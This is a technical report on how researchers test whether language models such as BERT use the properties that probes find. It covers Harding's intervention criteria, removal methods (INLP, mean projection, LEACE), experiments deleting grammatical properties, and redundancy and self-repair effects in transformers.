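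To deal with mistakes, Harding defines an edit that moves a vector towards a chosen value. The researcher picks a target distribution q, such as 100% "singular". An edit satisfies the *modify condition* if it brings the prediction of every plausible and successful probe g closer to the target:

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h(s)))

When q gives all the probability to one value, this divergence is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives that value. For the vector (−1, 1) and the target "singular", the divergence is 3.07 bits. Changing x₁ from −1 to 1 reduces it to 0.18 bits.

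An edit that meets both the modify and control conditions is a modify intervention, or replacement intervention. If the target is the true value, Harding calls the edit a correct intervention, and this report also calls it a correction intervention. A vector misrepresents a property if and only if a correction intervention improves the output in an expected way. In the waltzes example, the edit would change the predicted part of speech of "waltzes" from verb to noun. If the vector misrepresented the word as a verb, BERT should then give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

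This definition is slightly too broad. If a vector already gives the true value a probability of 0.88, an edit that raises this to 0.98 might slightly improve the output, but it would be odd to say that the original vector misrepresented the property. Harding avoids most of these cases by applying the test to inputs on which the system failed.

Yetman gives an example that raises the opposite problem. A map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, and a driver who stays on the highways reaches the destination as easily as with a perfect map. Correcting the side streets would not improve the trip, so on the working definition the map does not misrepresent them for this task. This is hard to reconcile with Harding's remark that misrepresentation does not always make the output worse.

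Yetman also imagines a driver with an accurate map who always lines it up the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Yetman uses the example to argue that correct and incorrect representation cannot by themselves explain success and failure, because the result also depends on how the system uses the representation. Harding's test can accommodate this. If a network fails even though its vector already carries the true value, strengthening that value should not help, and we should look for the fault downstream. Baker and colleagues call such cases "misuse".

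Calling something a mistake also presupposes a view of what the network is doing. Suppose a network follows the same procedure as the circuit that compares shapes and faces, except that one particular pair of different faces puts it into the state it normally enters for matching faces, so it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the two faces as matching. But we could also say that the state stands for "matching faces, or this particular pair", which describes the network perfectly and leaves no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require giving priority to a description that fits the network less well, perhaps because it is simpler or leads to better predictions. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and probes do not remove it, because researchers have already decided what counts as the true value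 when they label the examples used to train a probe.

### Which probes count?

Both the ablate condition and the control condition apply to every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for the downstream system, though Harding doesn't specify which probes qualify. Checking all of them guards against two errors. An edit might stop one probe from detecting number while the network still reads it in another way, so the output stays the same and number looks irrelevant. Or an edit might alter some other property without the chosen control probes detecting it.

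The set of probes must be restricted. A successful probe has to be accurate only on vectors like those the network produces, and an edited vector is often unlike any of them. An unrestricted probe could be accurate on all the real vectors and give any answer on the edited one. If such probes counted, no edit that produced a new vector could satisfy either condition.

Harding provisionally suggests that the probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same type should do at least as well. There is evidence that networks often encode properties in ways a linear probe can read, but the later layers of BERT are not linear, so requiring a linear probe could exclude the method those layers actually use. Harding also sees a use for experiments in which researchers randomly reassign the labels of different words and train a probe on them. A probe that succeeds must have memorised the labels.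 If the downstream system is unlikely to work by memorisation, probes that can memorise in this way are poor proxies for that system.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the vectors. They applied this principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure. A probe built like an attention head could extract up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT's vectors. A more restricted version, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23.

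Copying the design of a network component is a principled way to choose a probe, but it shows what the component could do, which may differ from what it learned to do. When Pimentel and colleagues examined the attention heads BERT had learned, none produced a pattern that closely resembled the grammatical structure. The heads might each use part of the information about that structure, or they might not use it at all. Copying the design therefore narrows the set of plausible probes but doesn't identify the one that matches what the component learned.

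In practice, nobody can check every member of the set, so Harding proposes training many probes and treating them as a sample. This takes little compute, because the researcher can record the network's vectors once and reuse them for each probe.

### Properties that vary together

The control condition raises a similar problem because, taken literally, it covers every property except the one the researcher wants to delete, including properties nobody has thought of. Harding recommends controlling for properties that appear in plausible rival explanations and, to protect the unknown ones, choosing the smallest edit that works. Harding also advises erring on the side of too many controls, arguing that unnecessary ones do no harm.

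The list of properties that an edit must leave unchanged should exclude any that have to change when the target property changes. For example, in the present tense, the subject's number determines whether the verb is singular or plural. If we required predictions about the verb's form to stay the same, we would rule out any edit that deletes number.

Correlated properties that could in principle differ are more difficult. Suppose that in every sentence we have, the subject is also the first noun, and x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, positive for singular and negative for plural. A probe that reads x₁ and a probe that reads x₂ then predict the number of the subject equally well, and likewise the number of the first noun. If we set x₁ to 0, the x₂ probe still gives 0.88. We can't tell from the vectors whether to call it a probe for the number of the subject, which we failed to delete, or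 a probe for the number of the first noun, which we successfully protected.

Harding recommends running the experiments on sentences that separate the two correlated properties, if such sentences exist. If researchers cannot change one property without changing the other, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which one the vectors represent. Correlation is a different problem from two properties sharing a vector, because unrelated properties can share a vector and different vectors can represent correlated properties.

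Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more cautious. They argue that if the sentiment and topic of a set of texts always change together, the evidence narrows the possible hypotheses but doesn't establish which is correct. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and a person can tell them apart only with a magnet, but they differed before anyone used one. Similarly, a network trained on sentences in which the subject always came first might respond to only one of the two properties, being the subject or coming first, when it met a sentence that separated them. If the available inputs don't separate two properties, that is therefore weak evidence that there is no fact about which one the network represents.

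### From one vector to the whole network

The original claim was that BERT would have failed without representing grammatical number, but the working definition of use covers only one vector on one input. If deleting number from that vector makes BERT choose the wrong verb, BERT's success depended on the information there. If BERT still chooses the right verb, it may have gotten the information from other vectors, so we haven't learned what it would do with no information about number.

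The distance between the edited vector and the output also matters. Harding worries that later layers could cancel the effect of editing an early layer, or that an unusual vector could cause a disturbance that grows from layer to layer. One suggested remedy is to use the network's own final step to convert the vector at each later layer directly into a prediction, and look for the effect there.

Experimenters usually report averages over many inputs. Suppose a network gets 100 sentences right and an edit reduces this to 70. The edit lowers average accuracy substantially, but the network would not have failed on 70 of the sentences. Joshi and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between the effect of an intervention in general and what would have happened in a particular case. They consider claims about particular cases largely unverifiable for language models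 without "controlled supervision".

A researcher can run the same network on the same sentence with and without an edit and compare the results, whereas a doctor can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. The comparison can't show that the edit removed only grammatical number, so we still depend on the probes for that.

The definition also replaces "would have failed" with "would have done worse". If the probability of "waves" falls from 99% to 60%, the output is worse by most measures, but BERT still gives the right verb the higher probability. At 50%, the two verbs are equally likely. Harding says how much worse the output must be depends on what we want to explain. That is reasonable for deciding whether a network uses a property, but a claim about failure needs a fixed standard, such as giving the wrong verb the higher probability. By that standard, deleting the subject's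 number would not necessarily make BERT fail on this sentence, even if its success depended on the number.

### Three ways of not representing a property

"If BERT had not represented the subject as singular" could describe several situations. Harding's definition of use is about one of them, in which the information about number disappears from a vector while BERT is processing the sentence.

The vector may instead carry the value "plural". BERT then still represents the subject's number, but wrongly, so it fails to represent the subject *as singular*. A switch to "wave" would be more informative than a drift towards 50%, which many kinds of damage could cause. But it would not be evidence about what BERT would do with no information about number.

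Not representing the property could also mean that BERT never learned to represent the subject's number. Its training would then have been different, and all its weights might be different too. It could have learned to match the verb to the nearest noun and chosen "wave" after "the man with the children", or to match the verb to the first noun and chosen "waves", which is correct. So a network that never learned to represent the subject's number might still get the sentence right, even if deleting that information from the actual BERT would make it do worse.

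Neuroscientists have found a similar discrepancy in animals. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* describes cases in which temporarily switching off a brain area severely disrupts an animal's behaviour, while animals with permanent damage to the same area are unaffected or recover within days. In one songbird experiment, the disruption may have come from the sudden effect on a second area that receives signals from the first. The bird's behaviour recovered once the second area had adjusted its activity. A network with fixed weights cannot adjust in this way, so a sudden deletion may exaggerate how much the network needed the property.

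Further training can give a network the chance to adjust to losing information about a property. Harding mentions work by Feder and colleagues (2021), who tuned an existing network until its vectors no longer carried information about a chosen property, while trying to preserve other information. The resulting network keeps much of what it learned while the property was available, so it differs from a network that never learned the property. It also differs from the original network with a single edited vector, because it had a chance to adapt to the loss.

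Deleting or replacing the property's value in the original network is the better way to find out why that network got a particular sentence right, because it leaves everything else the network learned in place. To find out whether any network of that design needs to represent the property to perform the task, researchers have to train one that never learns it.

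## Removal experiments: deleting a property and watching performance

The best-known removal experiment deletes grammatical properties from BERT. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a word, removed one property from it, and passed it to the final step, which predicts the word. They did not change the rest of the network. If BERT uses the property at that point, it should predict fewer words correctly.

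The experiments covered six properties. One was a word's dependency label, which gives its grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Two were part-of-speech tags, in a coarse set of 12 classes and a fine set of 45. The other three were labels for named entities (such as people and places), markers for the beginnings of phrases, and markers for their ends.

### Deleting what a probe can find

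The editing method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed mainly to remove gender from word vectors. It begins with a linear probe for the property. If the property has two values, the probe's weights define a direction w, which we can scale to length 1. The probe's answer depends only on how far a vector x extends along w, which is the dot product x·w. INLP subtracts that part of the vector:

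x′ = x − (x·w)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), then x·w = 2.6 and x′ = (1.44, −1.08). Every vector edited this way has a dot product of 0 with w, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. A probe for a property with more than two values has a row of weights for each value, and INLP deletes the directions of all the rows. The vectors whose dot product with every row is 0 make up the probe's "nullspace", which gives the method its name.

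After one round of deletion, a new probe trained on the edited vectors can usually find another direction that still predicts the property slightly, so INLP deletes that direction too and repeats the process. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the newest probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of what they would get by always guessing the most common value.

INLP removes only what linear probes can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

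Almost any large edit will harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In the random-direction control, they deleted the same number of directions, chosen at random. In the restoration control, they gave the information back by attaching 32 numbers that encoded the true label to each edited vector, then retraining the final step to use them. If accuracy recovered, they took this to mean that the missing label could account for the damage. If it didn't, the edit had also destroyed something else.

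### What happened to BERT

Before any edit, BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly on the data for the first three properties below and 94.00% on the data for the others. These figures are high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP (%) | After random deletion (%) | After restoration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
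| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Probe accuracy predicted these effects poorly. A probe could read phrase starts more accurately than dependency labels, yet word accuracy fell severely after deleting dependency labels and did not fall after deleting phrase starts. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after deletion was 0.085, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

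The dependency result looks the most dramatic but is the least informative, because deleting 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers leaves little information of any kind. Random deletion alone lowered accuracy to 12.31%, which accounts for about 82 of the 87 points lost. Restoration didn't recover the lost accuracy either. The result for coarse parts of speech is better evidence, because random deletion lowered accuracy by less than five points and INLP lowered it by 32.

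Elazar and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the word hidden, so that BERT had to guess it from context. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while random deletion reduced it only to 54.55%. Accuracy fell from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners, such as "the" and "a", but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it. A network without part-of-speech information would make this kind of mistake, so the result comes close to meeting Harding's requirement that the output get worse in an expected way.

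### Smaller edits

If deleting hundreds of directions damages everything, one remedy is to delete fewer. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) attributes the large number of directions INLP deletes to its probes. The probes are trained to find the widest gap between two classes, so they depend mostly on the vectors near the border. After INLP deletes the direction they find, most of the vectors in the two classes may still be separated.

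Haghighatkhah and colleagues' alternative, mean projection, averages the vectors in each class and deletes the direction that joins the two averages, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Both classes then have the same mean. On gendered word vectors, a single mean projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP also changed the word vectors in other ways, and following mean projection with a few random projections reproduced those changes, which suggests that INLP's later rounds mostly damage the vectors at random.

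Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then worked out the smallest edit that does the job. Their formula is

r(x) = x − S⁻¹QS(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors. S rescales and mixes the numbers in a vector so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Q keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts what is left. Of all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant, this one moves the vectors least, in average squared distance, while removing every correlation between them and the property.

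Belrose and colleagues prove that after the edit, which gives every class the same mean vector, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores its input. A linear probe's average score over the vectors in a class equals its score for the class's mean vector. If the penalty for errors is convex, as −log p is, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty for that average score. Since the classes have the same mean after the edit, they also have the same average score, so the probe does no better than if it gave every vector that score.

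Even when this guarantee holds, a later layer may be able to recover the property. Suppose that after an edit, half of all subjects are singular and always have x₁ = 0, while the rest are plural and have x₁ = 1 or x₁ = −1 equally often. Both means are 0, so the guarantee holds, but a later layer that squared x₁ could always tell singular from plural. Even the rule "plural if x₁ is above 0.5" would be right 75% of the time, which the guarantee doesn't rule out because accuracy isn't a convex penalty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores based on ranking, and adds that the guarantee covers a dataset as a whole and may fail within a subgroup.

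It can also be unclear what state the edited vector is in. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, used LEACE only to delete medical symptoms, which a patient may not have. It calls erasure "ill-defined" for gender or occupation, because the data contain no value that means "absent". Grammatical number has the same problem, since every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural.

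### The 2025 re-run

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the properties and compared the removal methods. Each removal has a control that deletes the same number of random directions. All figures are word accuracy in per cent, which was 94.12% before any removal.

| Property | INLP | Random control | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
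|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not reproduce the original finding for fine parts of speech, where random deletion had left accuracy at 56.47%. They attribute this to chance factors in INLP, which needed 765 directions for that property in their run and 585 in the original.

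The comparison with the random control is almost no evidence about whether BERT uses these properties, because the control was a harsher edit than the one it was supposed to match. INLP counted 779 directions for dependency labels, more than the 768 numbers in the vector, so a random control of that size must delete everything. INLP deletes less because its directions overlap. In the version with hidden words, for example, it counted 738 directions but reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425.

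With the gentler methods, deleting 41 directions for dependency labels lowered performance by about 14 points (mean projection) or 7 points (LEACE) compared with deleting 41 random directions, which did almost no harm. The original drop of 87 points therefore came mostly from damage to other things. The order of importance also changes, with fine parts of speech now mattering most, at 23 to 28 points. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because they had deleted such different amounts for each.

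So BERT did use something that LEACE removes along with dependency labels, but it would still have got most of its correct words right without that information. The 7-point figure could be too low, since the final step might read information that LEACE leaves behind, or too high, because labels correlate with particular words. A large share of determiners are the word "the", so an edit that moves determiners towards the average will also blur the identity of "the", which BERT needs to repeat the word. Consistent with this, when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech, accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points with either gentle method, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

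In the restoration control, putting the true labels back after mean projection or LEACE raised accuracy to between 96.58% and 96.83%, above the 94.12% that BERT scored before editing. In the original study, restored accuracy also exceeded the starting accuracy for four of the six properties. Restoring what an edit removed can't by itself make a network more accurate than it was at the start, so the extra accuracy must come from the control procedure. Elazar and colleagues report in a footnote that attaching the labels to *unedited* vectors and retraining also adds three to four points. The restored scores should therefore be compared with 97% or 98%, which means recovery was slightly less than complete.

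With hidden words the problem is worse, because the true label gives BERT information about the word that it would otherwise have had to infer. In the original study, restoring coarse parts of speech raised accuracy to 66.49%, almost ten points above its level before the edit. A retrained final step may also learn to use other information that the original one ignored. A successful restoration is therefore only weak evidence that the edit removed nothing but the property, though a failed one, like the 73.78% for dependency labels, is good evidence that it destroyed too much.

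### Deleting the answer without changing the answer

Unlike the BERT experiments, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used a task where the properties a network should need are known in advance. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single noun phrase. "She owns a dog" implies "she owns an animal", but negation reverses the direction, so "she doesn't own an animal" implies "she doesn't own a dog". The right answer depends on exactly two properties: the relation between the swapped phrases, and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference.

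A version of the language model RoBERTa got 79.79% of these pairs right. Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the vector that feeds the model's final classifier. Deleting the relation raised accuracy by 0.06 points, deleting the type of context lowered it by 0.09, and deleting the two in combination raised it by 0.32. By the usual reasoning, such small changes mean that the network used neither property.

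They then treated the correct answer as a property and deleted it. Linear probes for it dropped from 78.05% to about 41%, but the network's accuracy fell by only 1.57 points. This result refutes the usual reasoning, because a classifier can't give the right answer 78% of the time from vectors that contain no information about it. The information was still there, and the network's own classifier could use it even though the new probes could not. In Harding's terms, the edit failed the ablate condition, since the final classifier is a successful probe for the answer. A second version of RoBERTa lost 16.53 points in the same test, so the failure was not universal.

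Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP deletes too few directions when a property has only two or three values and the vectors are long and repetitive. If so, that would also weaken the finding about phrase boundaries in BERT, because INLP removed only 36 and 22 directions there. Elazar and colleagues offer another explanation for that finding: BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer uses them by the last.

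As an alternative, Rozanova and colleagues proposed "mnestic" probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP would delete. They added these directions back a few at a time and watched how quickly accuracy rose. Accuracy rose steeply with the directions for the correct answer and for the two properties combined, and almost as steeply with those for the relation between the phrases. With the directions for the type of context, it rose little faster than with random ones. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* reports that as few as three random directions could sometimes match the full network, so the comparison needs many random draws. Mnestic probing tests whether a property is enough for success. It can show that the network is able to use the property, but not that the network would have failed without it.

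### Larger networks

If a property is deleted at only one layer, later layers can rebuild it from the vectors of other words. Because LEACE does so little damage, Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer in turn, fitting each edit to vectors that had already passed through the earlier ones. They used this method, which they call concept scrubbing, to delete parts of speech from language models with up to 30 billion weights. They measured performance in bits of surprise per byte of text, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, scrubbing raised this figure from 0.69 to 1.73, while random deletion left it at 0.69. An older removal method, which does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in a vector, raised it to 3.24 and would have made parts of speech look far more important.

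The results for Pythia, another family of models, are harder to interpret. Scrubbing raised the largest model's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model would get by ignoring context and guessing words by their frequency. A network that lacked only parts of speech should be able to do at least that well, so some of the increase probably came from feeding later layers vectors unlike any they had received in training.

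Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied scrubbing to a small transformer they trained from scratch, so that it could not have learned the test constructions from earlier training. They trained it to translate English sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, then tested it on sentences such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The full network translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly, while a part of it that they isolated translated 91.4% correctly. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end reduced that part's accuracy almost to zero. Deleting dependency labels did not have this effect, which is one reason to think that part relied partly on something other than sentence structure.

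Most recent work on large language models deletes much less. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and delete one by subtracting its share of the sum. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026) did this in Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt pairs words with arbitrary labels, and the model has to find a known pair among distractors and give its label. On examples the model had got right, deleting nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Deleting sets of nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

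The targeted deletion did more harm than the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, but the size of the effect depended on the autoencoder. With a different type of autoencoder, deleting 25 features on the same task left accuracy at 76.5%. Hoang and colleagues had picked the features because they were active on nearly every example, without first establishing what they represented. The model would have failed without those nine features, much as Jonas and Kording's processor would have failed without certain transistors, but we can't tell from that which property it would have failed to represent.

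When researchers do know what a feature responds to, the effects of deleting it tend to be smaller. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identified features in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that each respond to a particular name when that name correctly completes a sentence. Deleting one reduced the model's preference for the right name and had almost no effect on sentences about other people. Yet with fifteen such features deleted at once, the model still completed 98% of the prompts correctly. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to one word or piece of a word in six models. Deleting such a feature significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. With one family of autoencoders, though, the word almost always stayed close to its original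 rank, which suggests that other features carried the same information.

Other researchers delete a single direction linked to a concept, using the same subtraction as one round of INLP. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this deletion is equivalent to LEACE when the activation vectors' coordinates have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with each other. Real activation vectors meet these conditions only approximately.

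Here the random-direction control removes too little, the opposite of its fault with BERT. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/d of a vector's squared length, which is about 0.1% for BERT and less for larger models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested 472 pairings of a concept and a model. Deleting the concept's own direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average. The median ratio of this reduction to the one from deleting a random direction was about 2,500. The paper does not treat that ratio as a measure of effect size, because deleting a random direction removes almost nothing. It also measured separation between vectors, so it does not show whether the models would have done worse at any task.

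A random deletion is a more informative comparison if it measurably changes the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting a fitted direction at every layer of a language model reduced the number of derailed answers from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers in each half but barely changed how many derailed.

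A stricter comparison is to delete a direction that represents something else. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found that removing one concept's direction eliminated 19% to 46% of the effect under study. The directions for the paper's 20 concepts overlapped heavily, so the edit also altered the other 19, but the effect survived when the edit spared what the concepts had in common.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) deleted the direction for the concept a prompt was about, and three models kept 72%, 71% and 61% of their correct answers. When it deleted the direction for an unrelated word instead, the models kept all their correct answers. One of the models, Ouro, passes its vectors through the same layers several times. Deleting the concept's direction during the second pass alone left all 42 answers correct, because the next pass rebuilt it. Deleting ten related directions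 during that pass left 6 of the 42 correct.

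## When performance survives removal: redundancy and backup

Some of the networks in the removal experiments performed almost as well afterward. Good performance after a removal doesn't show that a network wasn't using what was removed.

Suppose a network stores the grammatical number of the subject in two places, and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" if either copy has the value "singular". The network still works if we delete either copy alone, but fails if we delete both. A researcher who tests one copy at a time will find no effect either time, and may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the subject's number.

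Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each sufficient to produce it. Yetman warns that overdetermination may explain unchanged behaviour after an intervention. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the usual experiments on networks systematically miss such causes. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

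In real networks, removing one copy may have a small effect instead of none. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third, whose response levels off. For example, let the response be 1 − e^(−2(a₁ + a₂)), where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for a removed one. The response is 0.98 with both neurons, 0.86 with one and 0 with neither. Removing either neuron lowers the response by 0.12, while removing both lowers it by 0.98, about four times the sum of the separate reductions. Researchers usually set a threshold and ignore smaller effects, so they could discard both neurons. Mueller argues that this matters even if a large search can tolerate missing a few causes, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then be biased against those kinds.

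Preemption is a related case, in which one sufficient cause stops another from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) imagines a bank that refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, and so never checks her credit. Her credit is bad, so if she had been a man, the bank would have run the check and refused anyway. An auditor who changed only the applicant's gender would see no difference in the decision and might wrongly clear the bank of discrimination. A network has the same structure if a backup stays inactive as long as the main component works.

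### Dependence along a chain

Mueller's second problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, because it can hold at each step of a chain without holding between the first event and the last.

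McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a simple version for networks. The output is y = x + f, and a later component computes f = −x. Changing x changes f, and changing f alone changes y, but changing x leaves y at 0 because its direct effect on y and its effect through f cancel. Here the unchanged output correctly indicates that x makes no difference to y, even in the undamaged network.

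Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* examines when dependence carries through a chain. Suppose B depends on A and C depends on B. Halpern proves that C then depends on A if and only if some change to A gives B a new value, and the changed A and the new B together give a different C. But this condition is close to a restatement of the question, since it describes what would happen if we changed A and let the effects run.

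A second pair of conditions is easier to check. Each value of B must result from some value of A, and every causal path from A to C must go through B. The boulder example violates the second condition because the boulder can affect the hiker's survival by hitting the hiker as well as by making the hiker duck. Another of Halpern's examples violates the first. A dog bites Jim's right hand, so Jim uses his left hand to press the button that detonates a bomb. The bite changed which hand Jim used, but nothing the dog did could have kept him from pressing the button. Mueller expects neurons and attention heads to rarely meet these conditions because so many paths connect any two of them.

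Mueller's case study shows that researchers can miss relevant features if they look only for effects on the output. Marks and colleagues had mapped the features that Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million weights, uses to continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the map showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target in place of the model's output. This revealed features in the first layer that respond to particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers in any order, and then features for increasing sequences. A parallel path led from features for commas to features for commas in lists of numbers. Some other features, such as one for numbered citations, seemed incidental.

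So the model carried information about whether it was reading a list of numbers, and a later feature used it, but the original search missed this. Mueller calls the case an anecdote, and it does not establish that the chain breaks. The early features might affect the output too weakly to pass the threshold, or they might be redundant.

### Holding the backup fixed

Theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of particular events, offer a way to handle redundancy. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) keeps the counterfactual test but lets us freeze other variables at their actual values. In Alice's case, no failed credit check took place. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, the bank grants the loan, so her gender was a cause of the refusal. Her bad credit was not a cause, because improving it would have made no difference no matter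 which variables we froze.

For a network, this means removing the first copy while forcing the second copy to behave as it did in the undamaged run. The table shows the result of each test for a network that needs at least one working copy.

| Structure | Remove first copy | Remove second copy | Remove both | Remove first, freeze second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two active copies | Success | Success | Failure | Success |
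| Active copy and dormant backup | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |

The three ordinary removals give the same results for both structures, and only freezing distinguishes them. On Halpern's definition, the active copy in the second row caused the success and the backup did not. In the first row, the two copies together are the cause, and each is only part of it. An earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl allows the second copy to be set to "absent" even though it was present, so each active copy is a cause.

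These verdicts also depend on which variables we include. Halpern considers a forest fire in which lightning struck and someone dropped a match, and either alone would have started the fire. If the model includes a variable for "started by the match alone", we can freeze it at "no", and the lightning becomes a full cause. A network has thousands of intermediate states, so researchers using this test should report which ones they froze and why.

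Redundancy and backup make it necessary to distinguish three claims. "The network would have failed if this vector had not represented number" is false for every copy in the table. "The network would have failed if it had not represented number anywhere" is true for both structures. "The network succeeded because this vector represented number" is true of an active copy with a dormant backup, and partly true of each of two active copies. Harding's working definition of use depends only on the first claim, so it implies that the network uses neither of two active copies. To avoid this, the definition would have to require that deleting the information makes the output worse after we freeze a dormant backup or remove a second active copy.

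### Backup in language models

The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, which continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this behaviour partly to a few attention heads, called name movers, that output the remaining name. It also found other heads that normally don't output the name but start to when the name movers are disabled.

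McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with seven billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 add more to the score of the model's preferred answer. Later layers that normally lower that score also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that networks learn backup behaviour from dropout, a training method that switches parts off at random, but this model was trained without dropout.

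Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text rather than a single task. They measured self-repair as the head's direct contribution to the correct word's score minus the drop in that score when they disabled the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

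Perhaps 30% of this repair came from normalisation, a step in which the network divides a vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so dividing by the smaller size leaves everything else in it larger. This can happen even if no other part of the network has a copy of what the head supplied. For example, if the vector shrinks by 2% and the right word's score was 15, the division adds back about 0.3.

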